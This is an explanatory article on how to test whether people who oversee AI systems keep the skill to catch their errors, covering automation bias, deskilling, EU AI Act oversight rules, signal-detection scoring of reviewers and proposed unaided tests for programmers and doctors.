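# Measuring whether human overseers of AI keep the ability to oversee it

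## What human oversight of AI requires of the overseer

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who can correct its output, overrule it or stop it. A radiologist does it when checking a program's reading of a scan, and a programmer does it when approving code that an AI agent wrote. The European Union's AI Act will require it for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, from dates now set in 2027 and 2028. Oversight depends on the overseer still being able to tell when the system is wrong. An argument from the 1980s gives reason to doubt that this ability survives long use of a good automatic system, and researchers have since proposed several ways to test whether it does.

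Suppose a software team uses AI to write changes to an important service, and an automated checker analyses each change before a human reviews it, much as in the opening example of *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). All day, for months, the reviewer sees that the checker found nothing and approves the change. The checker is good, so few changes need a diagnosis from scratch. Then the checker goes down. Changes keep arriving, because code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, and the team's emergency plan has experienced staff review them by hand. The months of approvals don't show whether staff can review changes without the checker, because it was running for every approval.

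At that moment, the reviewer needs *oversight capacity*, which is the task-specific ability to notice that something is wrong, work out why, and judge what to do. Someone who is quick to find logic errors in payment code may be poor at spotting a leak of private data, so the number of senior engineers on the rota is a poor measure of this capacity.

### Ability and the other conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build the same purpose into their definition and describe three increasingly demanding ways of serving it. In handover, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the overseer spots bad outputs and overrides them. In synergy,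 the overseer relies on the system only where reliance is warranted, up to the point where person and machine together outperform either alone.

A skilled overseer can still fail. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. *Causal power* means that the overseer's action can change the outcome. If the stop button doesn't work, or the organisation ignores objections by default, the overseer has only what they call pseudo-options. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and follow through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so uneventful that no normal person could keep their mind on it. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.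 A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use the override to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that makes an overseer more likely to gain epistemic access, keep self-control and use power well. Oversight capacity therefore falls mostly under epistemic access, which also requires information. A skilled reviewer who sees only a two-line summary of a code change lacks access to what the change does, and so does a novice who can see the whole code base. Improving how the code is displayed may not give the novice that access.

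Too little time can undermine more than one of the conditions for oversight. An overseer with only a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand what is happening, and if the override is available only for an instant, they may also be unable to intervene. Accountability requirements can strengthen or weaken motivation. Having to explain decisions may make an overseer more attentive, but one who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass.

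Distinguishing these shortages matters when designing a test because they all produce the same visible result, a bad change that goes through. A reviewer who missed an error because the shift allowed only forty seconds per change needs more time, not a course in debugging. Similarly, a high score in a quiet exam room is evidence that a reviewer has the ability, but not that they have the authority or time to use it at work.

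### Bainbridge's argument

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reason for worrying about overseers' ability. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, restates it compactly.

Designers automate the routine parts of a task, leaving the operator to do the parts they could not automate and to monitor the rest. Monitoring well and taking over when necessary both require skill in the task. But much of that skill came from doing the routine parts, so it fades once the operator stops doing them. The operator is left to handle abnormal situations, which require more skill than the routine ones did. Better automation makes the problem worse, because with fewer failures the operator gets less practice before the next one.

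In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They add that the operator loses track of the immediate context as well as losing the skill, and that an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate outputs faster than anyone can properly review them.

The argument rests on two premises. The first is that disuse erodes the relevant skill. Studies of colonoscopy and aviation suggest that it does, though Gan and Gan caution that none isolates the mechanism. The second is that nothing else supplies the practice, which is partly a matter of choice because simulations or exercises in unaided diagnosis might replace the lost routine work. Aviation and nuclear regulators already require recent practice. Bainbridge's irony is best read as a prediction about what happens if the lost practice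 is not replaced.

Gan and Gan's model suggests that an organisation might rationally decline to pay for keeping its overseers skilled. The simulated organisation bears the full harm of every missed error, foresees the loss of skill, and chooses how much practice and training to fund. With a mediocre checker, it catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% at the moment the checker fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because practice is no longer worth its cost. These numbers follow from assumed parameters and don't measure any real team, but they show that a better checker can leave an organisation worse at catching errors when the checker fails, even if no manager is careless.

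*Ascertaining Learning* argues that overseers need little competence when work is easy to check. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are the factors of a third, however hard they were to find. Overseers need far more competence when no easy check exists, which is also where, according to the paper, AI is most tempting to trust. The paper adds that people are poor at judging how well they have understood something, and that the least able misjudge it most. A mathematics student might know the formal definition of a limit by heart but be unable to work with it, and so have trouble checking an AI's proof that relies on it. Asking overseers whether they feel competent is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

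### Four ways to miss the same error

If the reviewer lets a faulty change through, the reviewer's own state could explain it in at least four different ways, which need different tests.

Perhaps the reviewer read the change, thought one line looked odd, and approved it because the checker had passed it. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss problems that it does not flag. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the fault was available. A badly biased reviewer can score full marks on a test with the AI off, because there is no advice to defer to. To detect the bias, an examiner has to leave the aid on, have it give wrong advice, and compare the reviewer's performance with performance on similar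 cases without the advice.

A reviewer may also miss a fault because they never looked. *Complacency* is a decline in monitoring after a system has been reliable for a long time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version called "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. A test for complacency should be unannounced and take place during ordinary work, with faults about as rare as real ones, because people tend to look when they know they are being tested. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and an influential 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated both as effects of where people direct their attention. An examiner may need a log of which files the reviewer opened to tell them apart.

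A careful, skilled reviewer can still lose *situation awareness*, the perception and understanding of the current state of whatever one is overseeing. An engineer who returns to an agent after an hour and cannot say which files it has changed, or why, has lost it. A briefing might restore it in minutes. An examiner can test for it by stopping the work at an arbitrary moment and asking the overseer what the system is doing and what it will do next, or by staging a handover and timing the recovery.

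A briefing cannot repair *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The World Economic Forum piece describes a hypothetical lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, no longer notices what a contract strategically leaves out. The natural test is to have people work without the AI and compare their scores with earlier ones. Without an earlier score, a low result could mean either that the skill faded or that the person never had it. Mitchell and colleagues worry about the second case, in which people use agents from the start and never build the foundations.

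Which of these matters most in the opening case depends on how the checker fails. If everyone knows it is down, there is no green tick to trust, and the outcome depends on the reviewer's skill and awareness. If it fails silently and keeps passing changes, even a skilled reviewer may trust the green tick and never use that skill.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, who puts it to use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

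- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar.

Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

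This covers a good part of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, though they find little direct equivalent of fitting intentions. Neither provision attaches a measurement to these requirements, sets the share of errors an overseer should catch, requires a test, or specifies how often to retest. Gan and Gan point out that the Act leaves open how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, and how anyone would verify their competence for a period when an automated component is unavailable.

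In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) stress that the Act requires providers only to enable *awareness* of automation bias, although the overseer works for the deployer and many of the causes are organisational. Proving that bias occurred is also hard when nobody can establish the right answer independently. Awareness may do little to prevent the bias, since Gan and Gan, citing the Parasuraman and Manzey review, note that training and instructions have not prevented it, even among experts.

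Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes in how an auditor could check compliance. A checklist would include items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. An empirical test would have overseers work with a system for a set time and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but oversight that does not work can pass it. The empirical test requires money and expertise, its results may not apply in other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat it. Current practice may not meet even the checklist standard. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

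Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

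The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management. If testing overseers ever becomes routine under the Act, it will most likely be through the standards that are still unfinished.

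### Scoring a reviewer

Any test of how well a reviewer catches errors needs two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separately measures how well reviewers can tell sound items from faulty ones and how readily they reject items. Suppose that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it looks, expressed as a number. For sound items, these numbers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For faulty items, the curve has the same width but a higher mean, *d'* ("d-prime"), which is the reviewer's *sensitivity*. The reviewer rejects any item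 whose number exceeds a threshold *k*, the *criterion*, which represents how much evidence of a fault the reviewer demands before rejecting.

With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−k) and the hit rate is Φ(d' − k). Write z for the inverse of Φ, which turns a proportion back into a position on the curve. Then z(false-alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d' − k, and subtracting one from the other removes the criterion altogether:

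$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Researchers often report the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two curves, as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The reviewer leans towards rejecting when c is negative and towards approving when it is positive.

Take two reviewers, and 1,000 changes of which 20 are faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
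| False-alarm rate | 50% | 5% |
| d' | 1.282 − 0 = 1.28 | 0.524 − (−1.645) = 2.17 |
| c | −0.64 | 0.56 |
| Faulty changes caught | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound changes rejected | 490 of 980 | 49 of 980 |

Reviewer A catches more errors than B but is worse at telling faulty code from sound code. If B rejected half of all sound work, as A does, B would catch about 98% of the errors. If A rejected only 5% of sound work, as B does, A would catch about 36%. B's present behaviour may still be wrong where one missed fault could be a disaster, since catching 14 out of 20 errors may be intolerable there. The remedy would be to lower B's threshold for rejecting work, which an instruction might achieve overnight, whereas raising A's sensitivity would take training. An outage makes the hit rate misleading for the same reason, because a nervous reviewer rejects more work and catches more errors without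 getting better at telling faulty code from sound code.

The formula requires the two curves to have equal width, which an examiner can check by measuring the reviewer at several thresholds. A precise estimate also requires a fair number of cases. Gan and Gan put the standard error of d' at about 0.25 for a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items, at the performance level in their example. A test of that size would detect a gap as wide as the one between A and B, but would probably miss a slight decline from one year to the next.

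### Four views of what to test

Some argue that overseers should do the work with the AI switched off, including framing the problem and finding alternatives as well as spotting faults, because otherwise nobody knows whether they can manage without it. Others would leave the AI on and plant known errors in ordinary work, to see whether overseers defer to the AI or stop paying attention. A third view is that catching errors depends on the person, tools and organisation together, so a score for the person alone measures the wrong thing. Sceptics reply that testing overseers gives false assurance, since a good score can make people trust oversight that will still fail when it is needed.

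## The view that overseers should be tested with the AI switched off

When a reviewer catches nearly every bad code change with an AI checker running, some of that success is due to the checker. People who want overseers tested without AI doubt that anyone can tell from the reviewer's record how much. In their test, the reviewer may still be given code that an AI wrote, but has to judge it without live help such as the checker's verdict, a chatbot's explanation or an automatic summary.

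### Why a good assisted record is not enough

The signal-detection model that Gan and Gan use makes the problem easy to see. If the reviewer and the checker supply independent evidence, their contributions add up once sensitivity is squared:

$$d'^2_{\text{together}} = d'^2_{\text{reviewer}} + d'^2_{\text{checker}}$$

With its checker running, one of the simulated organisations catches 91.1% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is a d' of 2.99, or 8.96 when squared, of which the staff contribute 2.71 and the checker 6.25. A second organisation would have the same assisted score if its staff contributed only 0.25, the model's figure for people with no training in the task, and its checker contributed 8.71. If the checkers failed, the first organisation would catch 50% of errors and the second about 13%.

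Subtracting the checker's solo score from the team's score measures the reviewer's skill only if the reviewer's evidence is independent of the checker's and the reviewer makes full use of both. Gan and Gan point out that a team may score below the predicted total because the reviewer and the checker notice the same things, or because the reviewer defers to the checker. Subtraction can't distinguish these causes from a lack of skill, whereas testing the reviewer alone measures the skill directly.

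Signs of good oversight that are easier to measure are also unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested the code and looked over the results but did not gather the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The study concludes that none of activity, confidence or the correctness of the final result is enough to show whether someone is overseeing the work. This is a good reason to distrust activity logs and self-ratings, but a weaker reason to test overseers with the AI switched off, because the failures occurred while the agents were doing the work.

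The case for unaided testing also applies to disputes in which the AI is working normally. Suppose a patient challenges a diagnosis that an AI suggested and a doctor approved. If the doctor can only repeat the AI's reasons, the patient has not received a second opinion. According to the World Economic Forum article, human approval is just a signature unless the overseer "could still do the job without the AI".

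Nuclear power offers a precedent for regular testing. Gan and Gan note that licensed reactor operators in the United States take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who use AI agents should regularly work without assistance and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. This is mainly to preserve skill, though an employer could score some of the sessions.

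### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a minimum for what an overseer should be able to do alone, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. They worry that a user's own understanding can get worse while their assisted performance improves. The threshold is the least understanding a person needs, in a given field, role and type of deployment, to keep three capacities. By understanding they mean a working mental model of the task, including its logic and the system's behavior and limits.

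Take an AI agent that changes a payment service so that it retries failed payments.

*Verification* is the ability to find what is wrong with an output that looks plausible. For example, an AI agent might write that retries are safe because every payment carries a unique number. A reviewer reads the code and sees that each retry gets a new number, so a customer could pay twice.

*Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning when the system fails or misleads, under time pressure and without an automatic summary. For example, when duplicate charges appear at three in the morning, the reviewer works out that a slow bank connection triggered a retry, and that the bank treated the retry as a new payment because it had a new number.

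*Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise when work should not go ahead. For example, if a change relies on a bank interface that nobody on the team understands, a reviewer with this ability stops the release and calls someone who does.

According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one capacity cannot make up for failure in another. If the pass mark were 0.70, a reviewer who scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 on the three capacities would pass with an average of 0.75 but fail under this rule, because the third score is below the mark.

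They assert this rule without testing it, and it looks too strict for someone who works in a team. A reviewer who is poor at verification but sends every doubtful change to a colleague will still prevent many errors. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the best checker and the least skilled staff raises its detection during an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% by tolerating false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. Somebody then has to examine the extra rejected work and needs to be good at verification, so the rule is more convincing for the last person in the chain.

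It's also unclear whether the capacities are separate. Lin and colleagues themselves say that users who cannot reconstruct the reasoning lose the ability to detect subtle failures, which would make reconstruction part of verification. If that is right, reconstruction and verification scores should rise and fall together. Giving all three kinds of test to a large group of reviewers would settle this fairly quickly.

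To apply the threshold to a particular job, an organisation fills in a three-part template. It first lists the few rules and relationships that the responsible person must still be able to explain. It then chooses independent checks of whether the person can reconstruct the main structure, find logical faults and recognise when to escalate. Finally, it describes the signs of collapse, such as late escalation, unsafe approvals or an inability to diagnose faults.

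"Independent" here means without real-time assistance. Lin and colleagues object to the common practice of measuring people's understanding after an AI has explained the work to them, because a person may follow and repeat an explanation without being able to produce one. They don't want to ban all tools, and a programmer could presumably keep an ordinary debugger. But Lin and colleagues don't say exactly which tools are allowed, and an examiner would need a list because so many tools now have AI built in.

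### The checks for software and healthcare

Lin and colleagues name four checks for each field but don't explain how to carry them out, so the tasks below are examples of what an examiner might set.

| Field | Check | Possible task |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Walkthrough based on invariants (rules that must always hold) | Explain, step by step, why no customer can pay twice |
| Software | Diagnosis of an injected bug | Find the cause of a fault that the examiner has introduced |
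| Software | Code extension with the rationale first | Justify a design for a new feature, then write it |
| Software | Causal tracing after an incident | Work back from the logs of a past outage to its cause |
| Healthcare | Case-based reasoning without a summary | Work through a patient's full record |
| Healthcare | Review of a chart containing an error | Find a dose that is ten times too high |
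| Healthcare | Unaided differential diagnosis | List the conditions that could explain the symptoms and say how to tell them apart |
| Healthcare | Escalation with incomplete evidence | Decide whether to treat, wait or call a specialist when a test result is missing |

The software checks are meant to protect programmers' understanding of what the code assumes, how it can fail and why it was designed the way it was. The main sign that this understanding has collapsed is that debugging turns into "re-delegation", where the programmer can only ask the AI to fix the fault. Hidden faults then survive, and the design drifts until the system is hard to maintain or recover. A test without the AI suits this problem well, because a programmer who can only re-delegate will get stuck almost immediately.

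The healthcare checks fit their signs of collapse less well. The understanding at stake includes knowing the physiology behind a case, spotting contradictions and recognizing when to escalate. But the signs of collapse are deferring unsafely when an alert appears, becoming less vigilant, and failing to contest a bad recommendation when time is short. An unaided exam can miss all three, because automation bias and complacency appear only when the AI is on.

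The same difficulty arises in testing verification, which is defined to include a disposition to challenge the AI's output as well as the ability to do so. An examiner can measure the ability by giving a doctor a faulty AI-written chart. But the disposition matters most when the AI is running and usually right, and an exam with the AI switched off removes those conditions.

### How far the threshold differs from full manual skill

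Lin and colleagues think people can hand over a task without giving up the ability to govern it, and say they are not arguing for a return to manual work. The template requires what matters to oversight, "not full task mastery", and according to their abstract, the threshold doesn't require full reconstruction of the reasoning. A programmer who could no longer write the payment service from scratch might still know why it must never reuse or replace a payment number. If so, employers could preserve oversight at much less cost than the World Economic Forum article's standard implies.

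Other parts of the paper are hard to reconcile with this distinction from the abstract. In one passage, Lin and colleagues expect overseers to "replicate" the AI's reasoning themselves if the AI is down, disputed or mistaken. They also recommend drills that test whether the user can reconstruct the task from first principles.

The examples also mix oversight tasks with the work being overseen. In the walkthrough, the chart review and the escalation exercise, people judge existing work or decide whether it should proceed, as overseers do. Tracing an incident and diagnosing a bug are closer to the full job, since debugging is a large part of programming, and extending the code is programming itself. Making an unaided differential diagnosis is the doctor's central intellectual task, and the AI was supposed to make the doctor's skill less necessary.

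One could defend the distinction by saying that overseeing requires a lower level of skill than practising. An overseeing doctor might be slower than a practising diagnostician and still name the two or three dangerous conditions that nobody should miss. That seems reasonable, but the distinction then depends entirely on where the pass mark is set.

Lin and colleagues propose the Cognitive Integrity Threshold without measured cut-offs. They describe it as abstract by design, and leave it to future work to define the relevant kinds of understanding and find out which ones deteriorate under which forms of automation. A hospital that adopted the threshold would have to set its own pass mark, with no data on how many errors people just above or below it let through.

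There is some evidence that thinking and execution can decline at different rates. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. This supports testing the thinking separately. But in diagnosis or programming, such a test would be little easier than testing the full skill, because most of the work is thinking. Checking a mathematical proof, the example in *Ascertaining Learning*, has no easy shortcut either. The threshold therefore differs most from full skill where a few stable rules cover most of the danger, as in the payment example, and least in open-ended work.

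### The Human Cognitive Drift Rate

A single test against a threshold says nothing about whether someone is getting worse. For that, Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose the *Human Cognitive Drift Rate*, one of four measures in a framework that otherwise concerns the joint performance of person and AI. It is the change in a person's unaided score divided by the time between tests:

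$$\text{HCDR} = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

*Q_H* is performance on a specific task with the AI off, such as the share of faults diagnosed correctly. If a reviewer scores 0.80 in January and 0.74 in July, the rate of change is (0.74 − 0.80) / 6 = −0.01 a month, a loss of one percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida read a negative rate as a sign that the person is delegating in a way that erodes skill, and a rate of zero or above as a sign that skill is holding up or improving.

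The arithmetic is simple, but the number hides a good deal.

The July test may just have been harder. Examiners can guard against this by giving half the group the tests in the opposite order.

**Practice effects.** People often do better on a second test because they know the format or remember the cases. If practice added 0.04 to the July score, the underlying fall was 0.10 and the true rate of change is about −0.017 a month. Gan and Gan call for previously unseen cases, which would stop overseers from reusing remembered answers, but they would still know the format.

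**Measurement error.** Suppose that each test has 100 separate items. The standard error of the difference between the scores is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100}} \approx 0.059$$

which is about as large as the fall itself. The 95% interval for the monthly rate runs from roughly −0.029 to +0.009, so the reviewer might even have improved. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of this size, each test would need about 770 items. Gan and Gan's test of 200 cases has the same problem, since it estimates squared sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.8, while the loss they want to detect is 0.37 per period. They suggest longer intervals, more cases or pooling results across people. Pooling would help an employer judge a whole department, but it wouldn't say whether one particular reviewer has declined.

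A fall in the share of correct answers from 0.80 to 0.74 could mean a small decline in every skill, or better verification alongside a collapse in boundary awareness. It could also occur with no loss of sensitivity. For example, on a test where half the items are faulty, a reviewer might start with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the reviewer merely becomes more reluctant to reject work, those rates might fall to 54% and 6%. The share of correct answers would drop to 0.74, but sensitivity (d') would still be about 1.68.

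The rate also doesn't show what caused a fall, because less effort in the second test or a change in the person's duties can lower it as much as months of relying on AI.

Di Santi and Florida have tried the drift rate only in simulation. They say this was partly to avoid exposing people to conditions that might damage their skills, and they leave human studies for later. Their model has 1,000 artificial agents, each with six skills scored from 0 to 1, who face random tasks with or without AI. Di Santi and Florida set the learning rate for unaided work at about 48 times the rate for assisted work and assumed that relying on AI also erodes skill, so the simulation is not evidence of whether real people lose skill. At intervals the program withholds the AI and measures how the agents perform alone, including on harder or less familiar tasks.

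The drift rate differed little between patterns of AI use, even with deskilling built into the simulation. In one set of runs it averaged −0.0004 for agents who always used AI and +0.0001 for agents who never did, with a standard deviation of almost 0.004 between runs. Yet the agents who always used AI kept hardly any skill. In another experiment, Di Santi and Florida varied how quickly reliance erodes skill. The agents' retained skill ended between 0.33 and 1.00, while the average drift rate stayed between 0.0000 and 0.0001.

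This is probably because they recorded the rate over a final window, after the agents' skills had settled. A skill that is already lost can't decline much further, so the rate returns to zero. This is a serious weakness in a warning signal, and it affects their own rule that AI systems should perform as well as possible while keeping the drift rate at zero or above. All nine settings passed when they searched for the best one under that rule. An employer using the measure would have to start testing before the AI arrived, and report the current score and the total change since the start alongside the rate.

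### Replies and trials since

No published trial appears to have set a cut-off for the Cognitive Integrity Threshold or calculated the drift rate from real overseers' scores. Later work has mostly repeated or revised the demand for monitoring. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that organisations using high-risk AI track and report their operators' capacity over time, not only when certifying them.

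*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that the unaided test should be less central. It proposes mainly studying people in their normal work with AI available, recording for instance whether they still define problems themselves. But it accepts that any claim about a change in human ability needs a periodic test that isolates the human contribution. That test could be a brief task without AI, or one in which everyone uses the same fixed model each time. Keeping the model fixed rules out an AI product upgrade as the cause of falling scores. It also lets testers see whether people defer to the model, though the result wouldn't show what they could do in an outage.

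Researchers already use unaided tests in experiments with people. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a preregistered experiment on feedback that discourages people from handing their thinking to a chatbot, had participants work through nine learning items with an assistant available and then take a six-item test without it. The share of correct answers on that test was one of the experiment's main outcomes. Six items may be enough to compare the averages of large groups, but they are far too few to certify an individual overseer, because one lucky guess moves the score by 17 percentage points.

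## How unaided problem framing and the generation of alternatives can be tested

Overseers need two abilities that are harder to test than those measured by questions with a right answer, because nobody can write a complete answer key for them. *Problem framing* means deciding what question to answer, which facts and constraints matter, and what would count as a solution. *Generating alternatives* means thinking of options that the AI has not offered.

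In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old man has had back pain, tiredness and a mild fever for three weeks. His kidneys work poorly and he takes a blood thinner. A nurse asks in a note which painkiller he can safely have, and an AI recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, which could damage his kidneys or make him bleed. The recommendation is correct, and a doctor who checks it will approve it. But back pain with fever can mean a spinal infection, which can cause paralysis if treated late. Paracetamol may also bring down the fever that would have alerted the next doctor.

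Or suppose the doctor does ask the AI what is causing the pain, and it lists muscle strain, a worn disc and arthritis. Each is plausible in a man of the patient's age. The AI's mistake is leaving out spinal infection, so the list contains no false statement for the doctor to catch.

The same thing happens outside medicine. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, give the example of employees who complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but a designer who sees the problem as the frustration of waiting can improve the waiting area instead. According to Lin and colleagues, who proposed the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, experts do much of this framing while building a solution, when they decide which assumptions are critical and what evidence is missing. When an AI delivers a finished answer, experts lose that chance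 to frame the problem.

Executives seem to share the worry. In a 2026 report by the consulting firm BCG, 70 senior executives rated understanding and framing problems as the skill most critical to their organisations' performance, and judgement and decision-making as the skill most at risk from AI. These ratings are opinions about employees rather than measurements of them. People's ratings of themselves are not much better evidence. *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026), an experiment with 82 participants, found that using generative AI lowered people's view of their creative skills but not of their performance.

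### A framing test

There appears to be no standard framing examination for people who oversee AI, but an examiner could build one from existing parts.

The examiner needs a case whose first description is unclear or too narrow, as the nurse's note is. The doctor receives the raw record, including the medicines, the temperature chart and a few irrelevant details such as an old knee operation. The AI's recommendation stays hidden. So does any AI-written summary, because a summary that leaves out the fever has already done part of the framing. The doctor then has perhaps fifteen minutes to write down four things. A good answer might be:

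- **The question:** What is causing the pain and fever, and could it be something that needs treatment today?
- **The constraints:** His kidneys rule out some painkillers and complicate some scans, and the blood thinner makes a biopsy of the spine riskier.
- **The missing evidence:** Nobody has tested the strength in his legs, asked about his bladder, or sent blood to check for bacteria.
- **Reasons to stop:** If his legs are weak or he can't pass urine, he needs an urgent hospital scan, and the choice of painkiller can wait.

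A weak answer would restate the nurse's question, list the kidneys as a constraint and ask for his weight to work out the dose.

The examiner collects the statement before the doctor learns anything more. Raters who don't know who wrote the statement compare it with a guide that experienced doctors prepared beforehand. The guide should reflect what a good doctor could work out from the record, not what the man turned out to have. If he had a rare disease that no sensible doctor would have suspected that day, missing it doesn't show that the doctor framed the problem badly.

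Psychologists who study creativity call a similar ability *problem construction*, and they commonly test it by asking people to restate an ambiguous problem in several ways. Shin and colleagues ran such a test with 280 people who had design experience. Each participant received one of three social problems, such as an office that has grown too big for everyone to agree on where to have lunch. They then submitted two new framings of the problem and picked the one they thought was better.

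Shin and colleagues used a fill-in template from the design researcher Kees Dorst so that people wouldn't score well merely by writing well. It has three slots, for the original problem, the new way of seeing it, and the kind of solution that follows. A doctor might write that if the patient's back pain is seen as a possible sign of infection, and not just as pain to relieve, the next steps are blood tests and a scan.

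Fifteen raters then judged the framings for novelty and usefulness. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the 218 participants who worked with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the 62 who worked alone. The AI groups had the AI throughout, so the study did not measure how well they would have framed problems after losing it. The people working alone were in effect taking an unaided framing test, which took them 23 minutes on average.

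Medical schools already have a good way to present the patient in the objective structured clinical examination. Candidates move through a series of stations, some of them with actors trained to give every candidate the same history (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). An actor would mention trouble passing urine only if the doctor asked, so the examiner could see which missing evidence the doctor looks for.

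Showing the AI's plan first would turn this into a different test. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for writing tasks. Prompting them to identify a plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance more than asking what would happen if a step changed, although participants thought the what-if questions helped more. This finding is useful for designing review screens, but the plans had already framed the tasks, and identifying the assumptions in an existing plan is probably easier than framing a problem from a patient's notes.

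### A test of alternatives

In a separate exercise with the same patient, the doctor lists possible explanations for the man's symptoms and, for each, one finding or test that would help confirm it. Before the exam, a panel of experts agrees on the explanations that nobody should leave out. For this man, they might choose a spinal infection, an infected heart valve, cancer in the bones or bone marrow, and an aortic aneurysm (a swelling of the body's main artery that can cause back pain before it bursts).

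The examiner can score the list for *number*, *distinctness* (how many different kinds of explanation it contains), *quality* (how well each explanation fits the facts) and *coverage* (how many of the panel's essential explanations it includes). A list can score high on one measure and low on another. Suppose two doctors answer as follows, and raters score the quality of each explanation from 1 to 5.

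| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Muscle strain, ligament sprain, worn disc, slipped disc, arthritis, bad posture, old mattress, kidney infection | Spinal infection, bone marrow cancer, aortic aneurysm, worn disc |
| Number | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct kinds | 2 (mechanical trouble, infection) | 4 |
| Quality, added up | 3+3+3+3+3+2+1+4 = 22 | 5+5+4+3 = 17 |
| Quality, averaged | 2.75 | 4.25 |
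| Essential explanations covered | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Doctor A has the longer list and the higher total for quality, but would miss all four dangerous conditions. Coverage therefore needs its own pass mark. Peh and colleagues cite data showing the same problem in clinical exams at one medical school, where many candidates with high overall marks missed actions essential to the patient's safety.

A doctor could cover everything by naming forty diseases, but such a long list would be of little use. The examiner can prevent this by allowing only six explanations, listed in order of urgency. Coverage also depends on the panel, whose members may all overlook the same explanation, so raters should be free to credit a sound explanation that the panel missed.

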